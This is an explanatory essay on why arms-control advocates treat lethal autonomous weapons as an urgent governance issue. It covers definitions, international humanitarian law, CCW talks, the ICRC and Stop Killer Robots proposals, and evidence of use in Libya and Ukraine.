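# Why arms-control advocates treat lethal autonomous weapons as the urgent AI governance issue

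## What autonomous weapons are and which rules already apply to them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The United Nations calls these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), while campaigners call them killer robots. Governments have discussed them at the UN in Geneva since 2014. Human rights groups, the Red Cross, many AI researchers, the UN Secretary-General and most governments want a treaty to limit them and describe the need as urgent. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States are among those who oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough.

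### How an autonomous weapon works

The simplest test of whether a weapon is autonomous is whether a person chooses the specific target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, proposed this test in a May 2021 position paper (ICRC, 2021). A weapon is autonomous if a person only switches it on, and its sensors and software determine what it hits. If a person chooses the specific target, the weapon is not autonomous, however much computing it contains.

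A person activates or launches an autonomous weapon, and its sensors then take readings from the surroundings. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals among the possible readings. The weapon compares them with a target profile, a general description of the kind of thing to attack, such as the infrared or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. It strikes when they match. The person who activated it has therefore settled on a target profile, an area and a length of time, but does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where.

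Autonomous weapons don't require artificial intelligence. Once a soldier arms a landmine, any sufficient weight or contact sets it off, so the ICRC treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Machine learning makes it harder to foresee what will trigger a weapon, because people struggle to predict or explain which sensor readings will cause a trained model to identify a target.

Diplomats in Geneva use a similar definition. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on particular kinds of arms, whose Group of Governmental Experts has been drafting possible elements of an agreement. The December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The description still applies if an operator has set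 the parameters of the target, or if users intend only to damage objects or injure people, so the word "lethal" in the UN's name for these weapons adds little to the definition. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said the definition covers a system that selects its target from a class the attackers have specified. It does not cover a system directed at a particular enemy formation that the attackers have identified themselves, because people have then chosen the target.

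A remotely piloted drone falls outside the ICRC's definition because its pilot selects the specific vehicle or person and gives the order to fire. The drone may fly its own route, and its missile may lock on to a target the pilot has marked, but the pilot still selects the target. The definition also excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets while a person formally approves each attack. An officer who approves machine-proposed targets in a few seconds each has chosen them only formally, but a literal reading of the ICRC definition puts that officer in the same class as one who spends an hour on each.

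### Weapons already in use

Armed forces have used autonomous weapons for years, largely for defence. Systems on warships and at military bases shoot down incoming missiles, rockets and mortar rounds, and "active protection" systems on tanks do the same to munitions fired at the tank. Offensive examples include certain missiles and sensor-fused munitions, which find warships or tanks by their signatures. Loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they find a target, can also have autonomous modes for attacking radars and possibly vehicles.

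Militaries keep most autonomous weapons within narrow limits. The ICRC found in 2021 that militaries generally aim them at military objects such as projectiles, aircraft, radars and warships, and that most run in autonomous mode only for short periods. Many are fixed in place. Users put them where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out with barriers and warning signs, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Landmines are the main exception, and the ICRC knew of no other autonomous weapon then in use against people. Its 2025 paper describes general practice in much the same way, but that description may be becoming outdated. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflict zones, although they have not been widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more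 talks* (2026).

These limits come from engineering and military doctrine, and an armed force can relax them. It can also make existing weapons autonomous. Many remote-controlled systems already identify, track or select targets by themselves, but a person must authorise the shot. The ICRC argued that removing this step takes "a software upgrade or even just a change of doctrine". Its example is the remote-controlled sentry gun, which some states have installed at borders and bases. The gun selects human targets on its own. As far as the ICRC knew in 2021, a person still had to authorise each use of force, but manufacturers were already offering versions that would fire without authorisation. Two guns built from identical parts can therefore fall on opposite sides of the definition, which would make a treaty hard to verify by inspecting hardware.

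Autonomous weapons have military advantages over remote-controlled ones. An enemy can jam or cut the radio link that a remote-controlled drone depends on, while an autonomous drone can keep operating without it. One crew can also field far more weapons if nobody has to authorise each strike.

### The law that already binds their users

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to others, as the parties to the CCW reaffirmed in 2019. Its duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, not on the machine. Autonomous weapons are difficult for this law mainly because commanders have to judge whether a strike is lawful when they activate the weapon, before anyone knows what will trigger it. The debate centers on three rules.

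The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. If a weapon's target profile describes the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, civilians fleeing in similarly shaped trucks could also trigger it. The ICRC contrasts this with a weapon triggered by the signature of a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is less likely to set off. Such a submarine is a military objective by its nature, while a truck becomes one through soldiers' use of it and can lose that status within hours.

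Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a commander releases loitering weapons against an enemy's air-defence radars, one in an empty field and another beside an apartment block. Both may match the same target profile, but a strike on the second is likely to kill far more civilians. The ICRC accepts that a commander may weigh the advantage of each strike in light of the wider attack on the air defences. The commander must still be satisfied that civilian harm would be proportionate for every radar the weapons might find.

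The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to spare civilians, including verifying targets, choosing weapons with care and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If two autonomous weapons would achieve the same military aim, but one acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the commander may have to use the one that an operator can stop in time. The ICRC adds that in some circumstances the commander may have to choose a weapon that is not autonomous.

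How strict these rules are in practice depends on what counts as one attack, which lawyers have not settled. The ICRC holds that each time the weapon selects and engages a target is a separate attack, and that each attack begins when the weapon is activated. The user must therefore be sure in advance that every possible strike, over the whole area and period, will be lawful. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree. A government that treated a whole mission as a single attack could try to weigh civilian deaths in one place against military gains in another.

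Some autonomous weapons are already illegal, including any that are chemical weapons. Customary law also bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and the ICRC concludes that this ban would cover a weapon whose user cannot understand, predict or explain what it does. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of any new weapon they develop or acquire. Rules on weapons that go off without an operator's command have a precedent from 1907, when governments agreed that certain naval contact mines had to become harmless when their users lost control of them.

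The disagreement is over whether the existing rules are enough. Governments interpret the limits in those rules differently, which is one reason the ICRC wants a treaty to spell the limits out.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause soldiers unjustifiable suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and the prohibitions are in five attached protocols, according to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind by wars. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers matters most to campaigners because states agreed to it before anyone had used the weapon. States can join the convention without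 joining every protocol. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties to the convention and 111 to the laser protocol.

Any party may propose a new protocol. Adopting one is harder, because the parties decide by consensus, which in UN disarmament talks means that no state formally objects. A government can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, point out, but a single government that does object can stop a decision. Critics call this a de facto veto. At the CCW conference of November 2026, by the account of Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the other states settled for "elaborate". (Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.)

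The practice of deciding by consensus has a weaker legal basis than its effects suggest. The convention says that states must adopt new protocols in the same way as they adopted the convention itself. They did that without a vote in 1980 because, according to Rosert (2021) in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, the delegates could not agree on how to vote. Later meetings treated this as a precedent, but the UN's legal office advised in 1995 that it created no rule and that the conference was free to choose another procedure. Rosert, a political scientist in Hamburg, proposed a two-thirds majority. The expert group on autonomous weapons, however, must work and adopt its report by consensus under the mandate in the report of the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025).

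Consensus helps bring militarily important states into the talks, including those that doubt the need for new rules, and states are more likely to follow rules they have accepted. Governments that lose patience can also negotiate outside the CCW. Groups of willing states did this after CCW talks stalled, producing the treaties that banned anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008).

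### The advocates and the meanings of "urgent"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now usually called Stop Killer Robots (2026), is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that presses states to move from discussion to treaty negotiations. The ICRC has urged governments since 2015 to agree on limits, and since 2021 has argued that these should be legally binding. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit co-founded by the MIT physicist and machine-learning researcher Max Tegmark, published open letters on the subject in 2015 and 2017 that thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president called on states to conclude negotiations by 2026. Austria has been a leader among governments, and before the November 2026 conference it proposed treaty negotiations together with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New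 Zealand and Panama.

They all call the matter urgent, but the word can mean different things. One is that harm is near, a claim that battlefield evidence can support or weaken. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) makes this claim, warning that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving military technology.

Another claim is that the chance to prevent the harm is running out. The ICRC argues that this is true of autonomous weapons, and that weapons bans have worked best when governments agreed to them before armies fielded the weapon, as with blinding lasers. Either claim can be true without the other. A weapon may be years from hurting anyone when the time to ban it easily is already short, because armies are buying it and training around it. A ban can also remain possible after a weapon has begun killing people,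 as it did with landmines.

"Urgent" can also mean that governments should deal with autonomous weapons before other AI problems, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or systems that escape their developers' control. Most advocates assert that harm is near and time is short, but neither point shows that these weapons should come first. The ICRC, for example, calls binding rules "an urgent humanitarian priority" without comparing these weapons with other uses of AI. To justify putting them first, an advocate would have to estimate how much harm a treaty could prevent and show that the same political effort would achieve less elsewhere.

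## What the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross want banned, and why

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross now ask for nearly the same treaty. It would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot control or predict well enough and those that target people, and it would restrict the rest. The Campaign grew out of a call for a total ban and later narrowed its demand. The Red Cross began by asking for limits of some kind and later decided that they should be law.

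### How the Campaign's demands changed

Non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign in October 2012 and launched it publicly in 2013, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021, and more than 300 organisations now belong to it.

Much of the early case came from *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), which asked governments to pre-emptively ban "fully autonomous weapons", meaning future weapons that could choose and fire on targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch argued that these weapons would lack the human qualities that help keep soldiers from killing civilians, and that the law would deter less because it would be hard to hold anyone accountable. In 2016, it still wanted an absolute ban on developing, producing and using them (Human Rights Watch, 2016).

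Taken literally, that definition would also ban the missile defences already on warships, although Human Rights Watch was writing about future weapons. Stop Killer Robots now avoids this problem by calling for a treaty that would cover all autonomous weapons but ban only some of them.

The Campaign wants to ban weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control", its standard that a person must understand, decide on and be able to stop a particular use of force. Governments dispute the standard's exact content. A weapon would fail the standard if nobody could limit where or how long it operates, or if it could switch to a new type of target without human approval. The Campaign would also ban any weapon that uses sensors to target people, even if a person controls it. Users of other autonomous weapons would have to understand how the weapon works and the setting in which they use it.

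### Why the Campaign objects to targeting people

The Campaign's main objection is that killing people on the basis of sensor data violates their dignity. It calls this "digital dehumanisation", which its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* defines as reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. For example, a drone that fires at any human-shaped heat source detects only warmth and an outline. The Campaign objects to targeting soldiers this way as well as civilians, and the objection would hold even if the drone never made a mistake. Stop Killer Robots (2019) told governments that it was not driven by fear of "killer robots running amok".

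It is harder to explain why the ban should stop at weapons that target people directly. In its *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021), Stop Killer Robots accepts that vehicles may have people inside, but it would not necessarily ban weapons that attack vehicles, because those weapons' target profiles do not represent people. A tank crew could therefore die through the kind of sensor match that the Campaign calls dehumanising when the victim is on foot. The ICRC acknowledged in 2021 that people who hold this ethical concern often don't make clear which weapons it should rule out. The ICRC itself thinks the concern applies to every autonomous weapon that endangers people and is most acute for those that target them directly.

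One practical reason to draw the line between people and vehicles is that a soldier can surrender at any moment and stop being a lawful target, while a tank remains a military objective throughout a battle. The distinction also has a precedent in the 1997 landmine treaty, which bans mines that a person sets off but leaves anti-vehicle mines legal.

The Campaign also makes a separate argument about bias. It warns that recognition software may make more mistakes about marginalised groups, and that a profile based on race, gender or age would make prejudice a basis for deciding whom to kill. The strength of this argument depends partly on how a particular weapon performs, which testers could measure. The argument doesn't apply to a weapon that fires on everyone in an area, but the Campaign objects to such weapons because they may be indiscriminate. An army could try to keep civilians out of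 the area, but the Campaign considers this unreliable and says it makes civilians responsible for avoiding harm.

### The Red Cross position of May 2021

The ICRC first raised its concerns in public in 2011. When it began urging governments to agree on limits in 2015, it left open whether these should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices. On 12 May 2021 it came down in favour of binding rules and recommended that states:

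1. Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
2. Ban autonomous weapons that apply force against people, whether by design or because of how a force uses them.
3. Restrict all others through a combination of limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces may use them, together with requirements for human supervision and timely deactivation.

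The ban on unpredictable weapons would put into a treaty what the ICRC believes customary law already forbids. The ICRC was particularly concerned about machine-learning systems that change their own targeting during use, because the weapon in the field may no longer match the one that was legally reviewed before deployment.

The ICRC gave a legal reason, as well as the ethical one, for the ban on targeting people. Whether an attacker may lawfully shoot someone often depends on conduct and intentions that a target profile cannot capture. The ICRC later gave the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base, who is a lawful target during the theft if stealing them to help the enemy, but not if stealing them for personal gain. Surrender is just as difficult to judge, because a soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Governments also disagree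 about the white flag, which France and Belgium treat as a sign of surrender and the United States and Canada treat as a request to talk.

The ICRC developed the legal argument in a paper of October 2025, which does not cover ethics, accountability or the spread of these weapons to armed groups. The paper keeps the three recommendations but makes some of them stricter. In 2021 the ICRC had suggested, as examples, limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and limiting use to places without civilians. By 2025 it wanted a treaty to require both limits. It also asked for a cap on the number of attacks each weapon can make.

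The later paper is more flexible on supervision. Users must be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off "to the maximum extent feasible", and where they cannot, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

The biggest change may be that the ICRC now names weapons that incorporate machine learning, and some swarms, as likely examples of unpredictable weapons. Governments that applied this strictly could end up banning many weapons that use AI to recognise targets, including some aimed only at military vehicles. The ICRC also warned that releasing large numbers of anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise surrender might violate the old rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

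### How the rules would apply to three weapons

Neither proposal would ban the automatic systems that defend warships against missiles. An incoming missile is always a military objective and has nobody aboard, and an operator can usually stop the system. The ICRC's restrictions would still limit where a navy could use these systems. A captain could leave one in automatic mode on the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds, but might have to switch automatic mode off in a busy harbour.

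A loitering weapon that searches for enemy radars is a harder case. Military radars are acceptable targets under the ICRC's rules if the target profile excludes radars at civilian airports. But the weapon may search a wide area for a long time, and the enemy may have put a radar beside an apartment block. The ICRC would allow the weapon only where there are no civilians, such as over an empty desert, and would limit its flying time and number of strikes. The weapon would also need a way to destroy or disable itself, because the operator cannot call off an attack if the enemy jams the radio link.

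Both the Campaign and the ICRC would ban a quadcopter that finds and attacks people who match a profile, regardless of its accuracy or where it was used. In 2021 the ICRC listed hand-held armed quadcopters with facial recognition among the systems that could become autonomous weapons. The Campaign's ban would cover both a quadcopter that searches for a specific face and one that attacks anyone carrying a rifle.

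That quadcopter could fall outside both bans if an operator approved each shot, however quickly, because it would then no longer be autonomous. The Campaign recognises this problem in its 2025 submission, citing reports that Israeli forces in Gaza approved large numbers of human targets suggested by software, with minimal checking. It argues that such strikes are close to autonomous ones and that a treaty on autonomous weapons may not be enough. Its dignity argument therefore applies to some strikes that its proposed ban would not cover.

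### Why a small error rate can still kill many civilians

An example with invented figures shows why the ICRC wants to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians. Suppose an army uses a recogniser in a town with 50 fighters and 9,950 civilians. It correctly flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. On average, it will flag 47.5 fighters and 99.5 civilians, so about two in three of the people flagged will be civilians.

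If the army uses the same recogniser where there are 50 fighters and only 100 civilians, it still flags 47.5 fighters on average, but just one civilian. About 1 in 48 of the people flagged is then a civilian, only because there are fewer civilians to mistake for fighters. To do as well in the town, the recogniser would have to wrongly flag only about one civilian in 10,000, instead of one in 100.

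The ICRC would ban this weapon in both places because it targets people. But the same arithmetic applies to weapons that the ICRC would only restrict, such as one that targets armoured personnel carriers on roads full of buses. A test result such as "99% of civilian vehicles correctly ignored" is little help in judging the danger unless the user also knows how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

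None of this shows that people make fewer mistakes. A soldier with the same error rates, judging the same 10,000 people, would pick out just as many civilians.

### Whether machines could obey the law better than soldiers

Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion, and some opponents of a ban argue that machines could kill fewer. They usually cite the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. A robot feels no fear and has no life to protect, so its makers could program it to hold its fire until it has identified a target with high confidence, even while under attack.

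The ICRC replied in 2021 that people use autonomous weapons just as they use other weapons, so the comparison should be between people who choose their specific targets and people who don't, rather than between humans and machines. People who use autonomous weapons know less about what they will hit, so the ICRC concluded that autonomy makes it harder to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. It added that armies can use new technology to improve precision and still choose their targets. If software can tell a farmer from a fighter, for example, it could warn a drone pilot who is about to fire on the farmer.

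This is a good answer where the pilot has a working radio link and enough time to respond. Where the enemy has jammed the link, the realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon may be an artillery barrage. The ICRC identified the right comparison but did not settle its result, because it reasoned from how the weapons work and gave no casualty figures for either side of the comparison. If using autonomous weapons against tanks killed fewer civilians than shelling the same tanks, the ICRC would be wrong about that use, and its legal case for restricting it would be much weaker.

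A partial answer in the 2025 paper is that governments have often restricted weapons that armies could sometimes use lawfully, after weighing their military value against humanitarian, legal and ethical risks. But that weighing would also have to include any reduction in civilian deaths, which would count in favour of the weapon.

Such evidence would not refute the dignity argument, which does not depend on how many people die. Human Rights Watch similarly argued that confining these weapons to certain locations would not ensure respect for the dignity of civilians or combatants. But if autonomous weapons did save lives, a ban based on dignity would lead to more deaths. Its supporters would have to explain to civilians in a war zone why they should accept a higher risk of being killed by a shell so that no one is killed because of a sensor match.

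Artillery creates another difficulty for the dignity argument. A gunner who shells a map reference may never see the people there or consider any of them individually, and few people would call for a ban on artillery for that reason. One difference the ICRC points to is that a person may decide not to kill even when the law would allow it. A sniper or drone pilot watching someone can do this, but a gunner firing over the horizon has much less opportunity. The dignity argument is therefore strongest when an autonomous weapon would replace someone who can see the target, and weaker when it would replace artillery.

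### Who is responsible for an unlawful strike

The Campaign also argues that autonomous weapons would leave nobody properly responsible for unlawful deaths. *Problems with autonomous weapons*, its list of nine objections, says that people who make no meaningful decisions cannot properly be responsible for the results, and that it would be unjust to punish someone for a weapon they could not effectively control. Elsewhere the Campaign asks whether responsibility would fall on the people who programmed the weapon, those who set its variables or the military commander.

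The ICRC argued in its 2025 paper that the commander who launches the weapon remains responsible, because a person always makes the decision to launch. It regards activating a weapon without knowing what could trigger it as an indiscriminate attack, comparable to firing blind. The launch itself is the violation, so investigators do not need to find a human decision behind each strike.

This answer deals with reckless commanders, though criminal courts may still require proof of what they knew or intended. It helps less when a commander has been careful. If an officer uses a well-tested weapon in a small area with no known civilians, and it destroys a bus because of a fault nobody could have foreseen, perhaps nobody has committed a crime. But the same could happen with a guided bomb whose steering fails, and governments have not banned guided bombs for that reason.

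The accountability argument is much stronger when nobody can explain why the weapon fired. Investigators may then be unable to tell whether the commander was careless or unlucky, and the victims' families may never learn what happened. This is a good reason to ban unpredictable weapons, but it gives much less support to a ban on predictable weapons that target people. For that ban, the Campaign and the ICRC have to rely on arguments about dignity and the difficulty of recognising who is protected from attack.

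## Why the 2015 open letter said to act early, and how its forecast has held up

The claim that governments must act early depends on a forecast of how the weapons will develop and spread, because the objections to letting machines target people would be just as strong in twenty years. AI researchers made the best-known version of that forecast in an open letter released on 28 July 2015 at a conference in Buenos Aires (full text in Stop Killer Robots, 2015).

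### The letter's argument

The signatories were thinking of weapons such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. They argued that:

1. Armies could deploy such weapons "within years, not decades".
2. If any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable".
3. The weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, unlike nuclear bombs, so all significant military powers would mass-produce them cheaply.
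4. They would then reach the black market, and terrorists, dictators and warlords could use them for assassinations, repression and ethnic killing.
5. Governments should therefore prevent the race by banning offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

This argument holds even if the weapons work as intended. A drone that reliably kills members of one ethnic group is more useful to a warlord than an inaccurate one, so better technology makes the problem worse. Much of the Red Cross's case, by contrast, is about weapons hitting the wrong people. The signatories noted that robots could reduce an army's own casualties and so make it more willing to go to war, but they thought the arms race mattered more.

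The letter's argument is weakest where it moves from predicting an arms race to proposing a ban. If any one major power can start the race, a ban has to restrain all of them, and the signatories didn't explain why a state that distrusts its rivals would join.

About 1,500 researchers had signed the letter when it was released, according to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015). A day later, Tegmark counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). A later, undated count gives 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. The researchers' signatures are good evidence about what was technically feasible, but weaker evidence about arms races and black markets, on which AI researchers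 have no special expertise.

### Russell's scaling argument and "Slaughterbots"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped announce the letter, added that a few people could buy and program a million autonomous weapons. A million Kalashnikov rifles can also kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them and a whole country supports those soldiers. In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) therefore expected autonomous weapons to become weapons of mass destruction that favour terrorists and criminals over states.

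Russell and the Future of Life Institute dramatised this in "Slaughterbots", a short film released in November 2017. A chief executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries an explosive charge. Attackers later use such drones for assassinations and terrorism. Russell told Crowder (2017) that he had the idea after failing to get the risk across. He was worried about people launching as many weapons as they liked, but a senior US defence official had assured him only that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI in the *Terminator* films.

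Russell said that building the film's drones would take no research breakthroughs, and guessed that a wartime crash programme could do it in under two years. Jones (2021) acknowledged in *Special Newsletter*, when the institute released a sequel, that some critics had called the film unrealistic. Nobody is known to have used swarms like the film's, but that doesn't refute Russell's estimate, which was for a crash programme.

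In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020), Anthony Aguirre, who works with the institute, estimated the scenario's cost. He assumed that a mass-produced drone would cost $100. If half of the drones failed, each death would take $200 worth of them, and he doubled that to cover delivery. At $400 per death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million.

The argument depends mostly on the $100 figure. Very cheap drones fly only short distances, most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and defenders would adapt. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* argues that a global catastrophe would require drones costing less than a dollar each, weak defences, and armies that adopt swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians. The paper concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten human survival. An attack could still kill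 thousands of people without meeting those conditions.

Russell also pointed out a limit to his argument. Someone with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who were more effective at the time. Autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands of drones. The danger therefore comes mainly from whoever can obtain weapons in bulk, which is why he compared a ban to the Chemical Weapons Convention. He credited that treaty with preventing mass production of poison gas, even though it doesn't stop anyone from making a small batch.

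### Whether autonomous drones have killed anyone

Some autonomous weapons were already decades old when the researchers signed the letter. Israel's Harpy, a loitering weapon developed in the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dive on any enemy radar it detects. But the letter's forecast was about machines that find and kill people, and the evidence for those is weaker than many headlines suggest.

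The first widely reported case was in Libya, where the Tripoli government's forces, equipped by Turkey, drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops in March 2020. According to a UN expert panel's report, UN Security Council (2021), remotely piloted aircraft or autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish quadcopter, hunted down the retreating troops. The panel added that users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link.

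Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* treated the UN panel's report as proof that autonomous weapons had been used. The panel wrote that such weapons had harassed Haftar's retreating troops, but it left open whether the weapons were choosing their own targets, and it did not report that a drone acting alone had killed anyone. Some press coverage applied the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's troops, but the panel used it for losses of air-defence systems.

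Experts disagreed about what had happened. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article in which the analyst Zachary Kallenborn says the panel "heavily implies" that AI chose targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could be used that way, but that nobody knew whether it had been. Kallenborn also noted that the drone looks the same whether it is operating autonomously or under human control, so wreckage and video may never show which mode was used.

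In Ukraine, most of the AI on drones helps them reach a target. Some software can steer a drone to its target after jamming cuts the radio link. The website Trench Art reports that this software spread widely on short-range quadcopters in 2025 and on longer-range aircraft in 2026. If the operator chose the target before losing contact, the strike is only semi-autonomous. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that such systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own.

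The Hornet, an American-made loitering weapon, is harder to classify. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 at targets inside Russia in about three months, according to a defence source quoted in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The source said most of those strikes used "AI guidance and targeting". The weapon can detect, track and engage targets by itself, but it is unclear whether a person chose each target. A Russian security source said most of the Ukrainian drones striking Russia follow pre-programmed routes, which suggests that people often choose the target in advance. If the software chose the targets in even a tenth of the Hornet strikes, Ukraine would have carried out more than 1,000 autonomous attacks in one summer.

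The clearest claim of autonomous killing concerns a single test. On 10 June, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported that Ukraine had tested drones set to destroy anything in a given area. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the government has not confirmed it. A drone developer is well placed to know about such a test but may gain from advertising it.

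Evidence from other wars is weaker still. The UN children's agency said that drones flying up to 1,500 kilometres had hit as many as 15 power stations in Sudan in October 2026. Their long range doesn't make them autonomous, because a drone sent to a power station's coordinates is attacking a target that a person chose. Small Wars Journal describes AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran, with people making the final decision.

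Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use of fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. On the same day, a Red Cross official said that such weapons "already exist". The two statements are compatible because the Red Cross definition covers older weapons such as ship defences, while the unconfirmed reports concern newer AI-guided drones. In November, even activists claimed only a few cases of use.

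The forecast of "years, not decades" was therefore about right for the technology. An army could probably have built a crude version of the letter's quadcopter within ten years, and Ukraine may have done so. Routine use has come more slowly. A Ukrainian drone developer said in Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely.

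### Whether an arms race followed

The UN and the Red Cross said in August 2026 that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway". Events in Ukraine support that claim, although the race did not start quite as the letter's signatories expected. They thought one major power would push ahead and others would follow. In Ukraine, much of the incentive for autonomy came from jamming, and a treaty would not remove that incentive.

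The race has not yet removed every restraint. Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, even though it is fighting for survival and would gain from cheaper attacks. But officials and defence companies have discussed loosening the rule. One academic saw the test at Chasiv Yar as a sign that drones work better with people involved. If that is right, armies may keep people in control for military reasons, at least until the software improves.

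The signatories also wrote that most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons. That may still be true, but a ban can't rely on it, because an arms maker needs only a small minority of them. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded the company that makes the Hornet and developed its targeting software.

### Whether the weapons have spread to terrorists and dictators

The signatories' warning about black markets has the least support so far. A UN disarmament official said in August 2026 that autonomous capabilities were becoming cheaper and easier to add to existing weapons, and urged governments to act while the weapons "have not yet proliferated beyond control", according to UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapons controls*. The Kargu-2 reached Libya in breach of a UN arms embargo, but a state supplied it to a UN-recognised government.

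Terrorists may have little use for autonomy. *On AI weapons*, a sceptical essay by the pseudonymous kbog (2019), argued that a murderer who wants to kill one person would do better to pilot a drone manually, and that a military ban would do little against terrorists who can adapt civilian technology. Russell's comparison with chemical weapons is a partial answer, since a treaty could keep factories from producing the large stocks that terrorists might buy or steal. But a treaty would give much less protection against a small group that writes its own software.

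Use by dictators is a more plausible danger. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd sometimes refuse, and a regime that can use autonomous weapons instead has less to fear from a revolt. kbog thought opponents of these weapons should worry about this instead of accidents and moral dilemmas. A treaty on weapons of war might not cover their use by police at home.

### Whether the chance to act early has passed

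For more than a decade, advocates have said that the window for action is closing. In August 2015, the *Scientific American* essay described it as "rapidly closing", and in January 2016, Russell called the next 12 to 18 months crucial. Taken literally, these warnings implied that the chance would be gone by 2018, but in 2026 the UN was still urging governments to seize the "current window of opportunity".

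The warnings were too precise, but the reasoning behind them was sound. A ban in 2015 would have required most armies to give up AI-guided weapons they didn't yet have. A ban today could require Ukraine to limit software that helps its drones get through Russian jamming. States would now give up more by agreeing, even if nobody can say exactly when agreement will become impossible.

Some opponents of these weapons think it is too late for a complete ban. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argued in a conference presentation that it would have been best never to develop "killer robots", but that they are now too numerous and too useful to ban completely. In their view, the weapons that governments ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective. Blinding lasers, one of several precedents in the letter, fit that description better than drones do. The researchers therefore favoured limits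 on development, use and autonomy, which is close to what the Red Cross and the Campaign now want for most of these weapons.

### Whether these weapons should come before other AI problems

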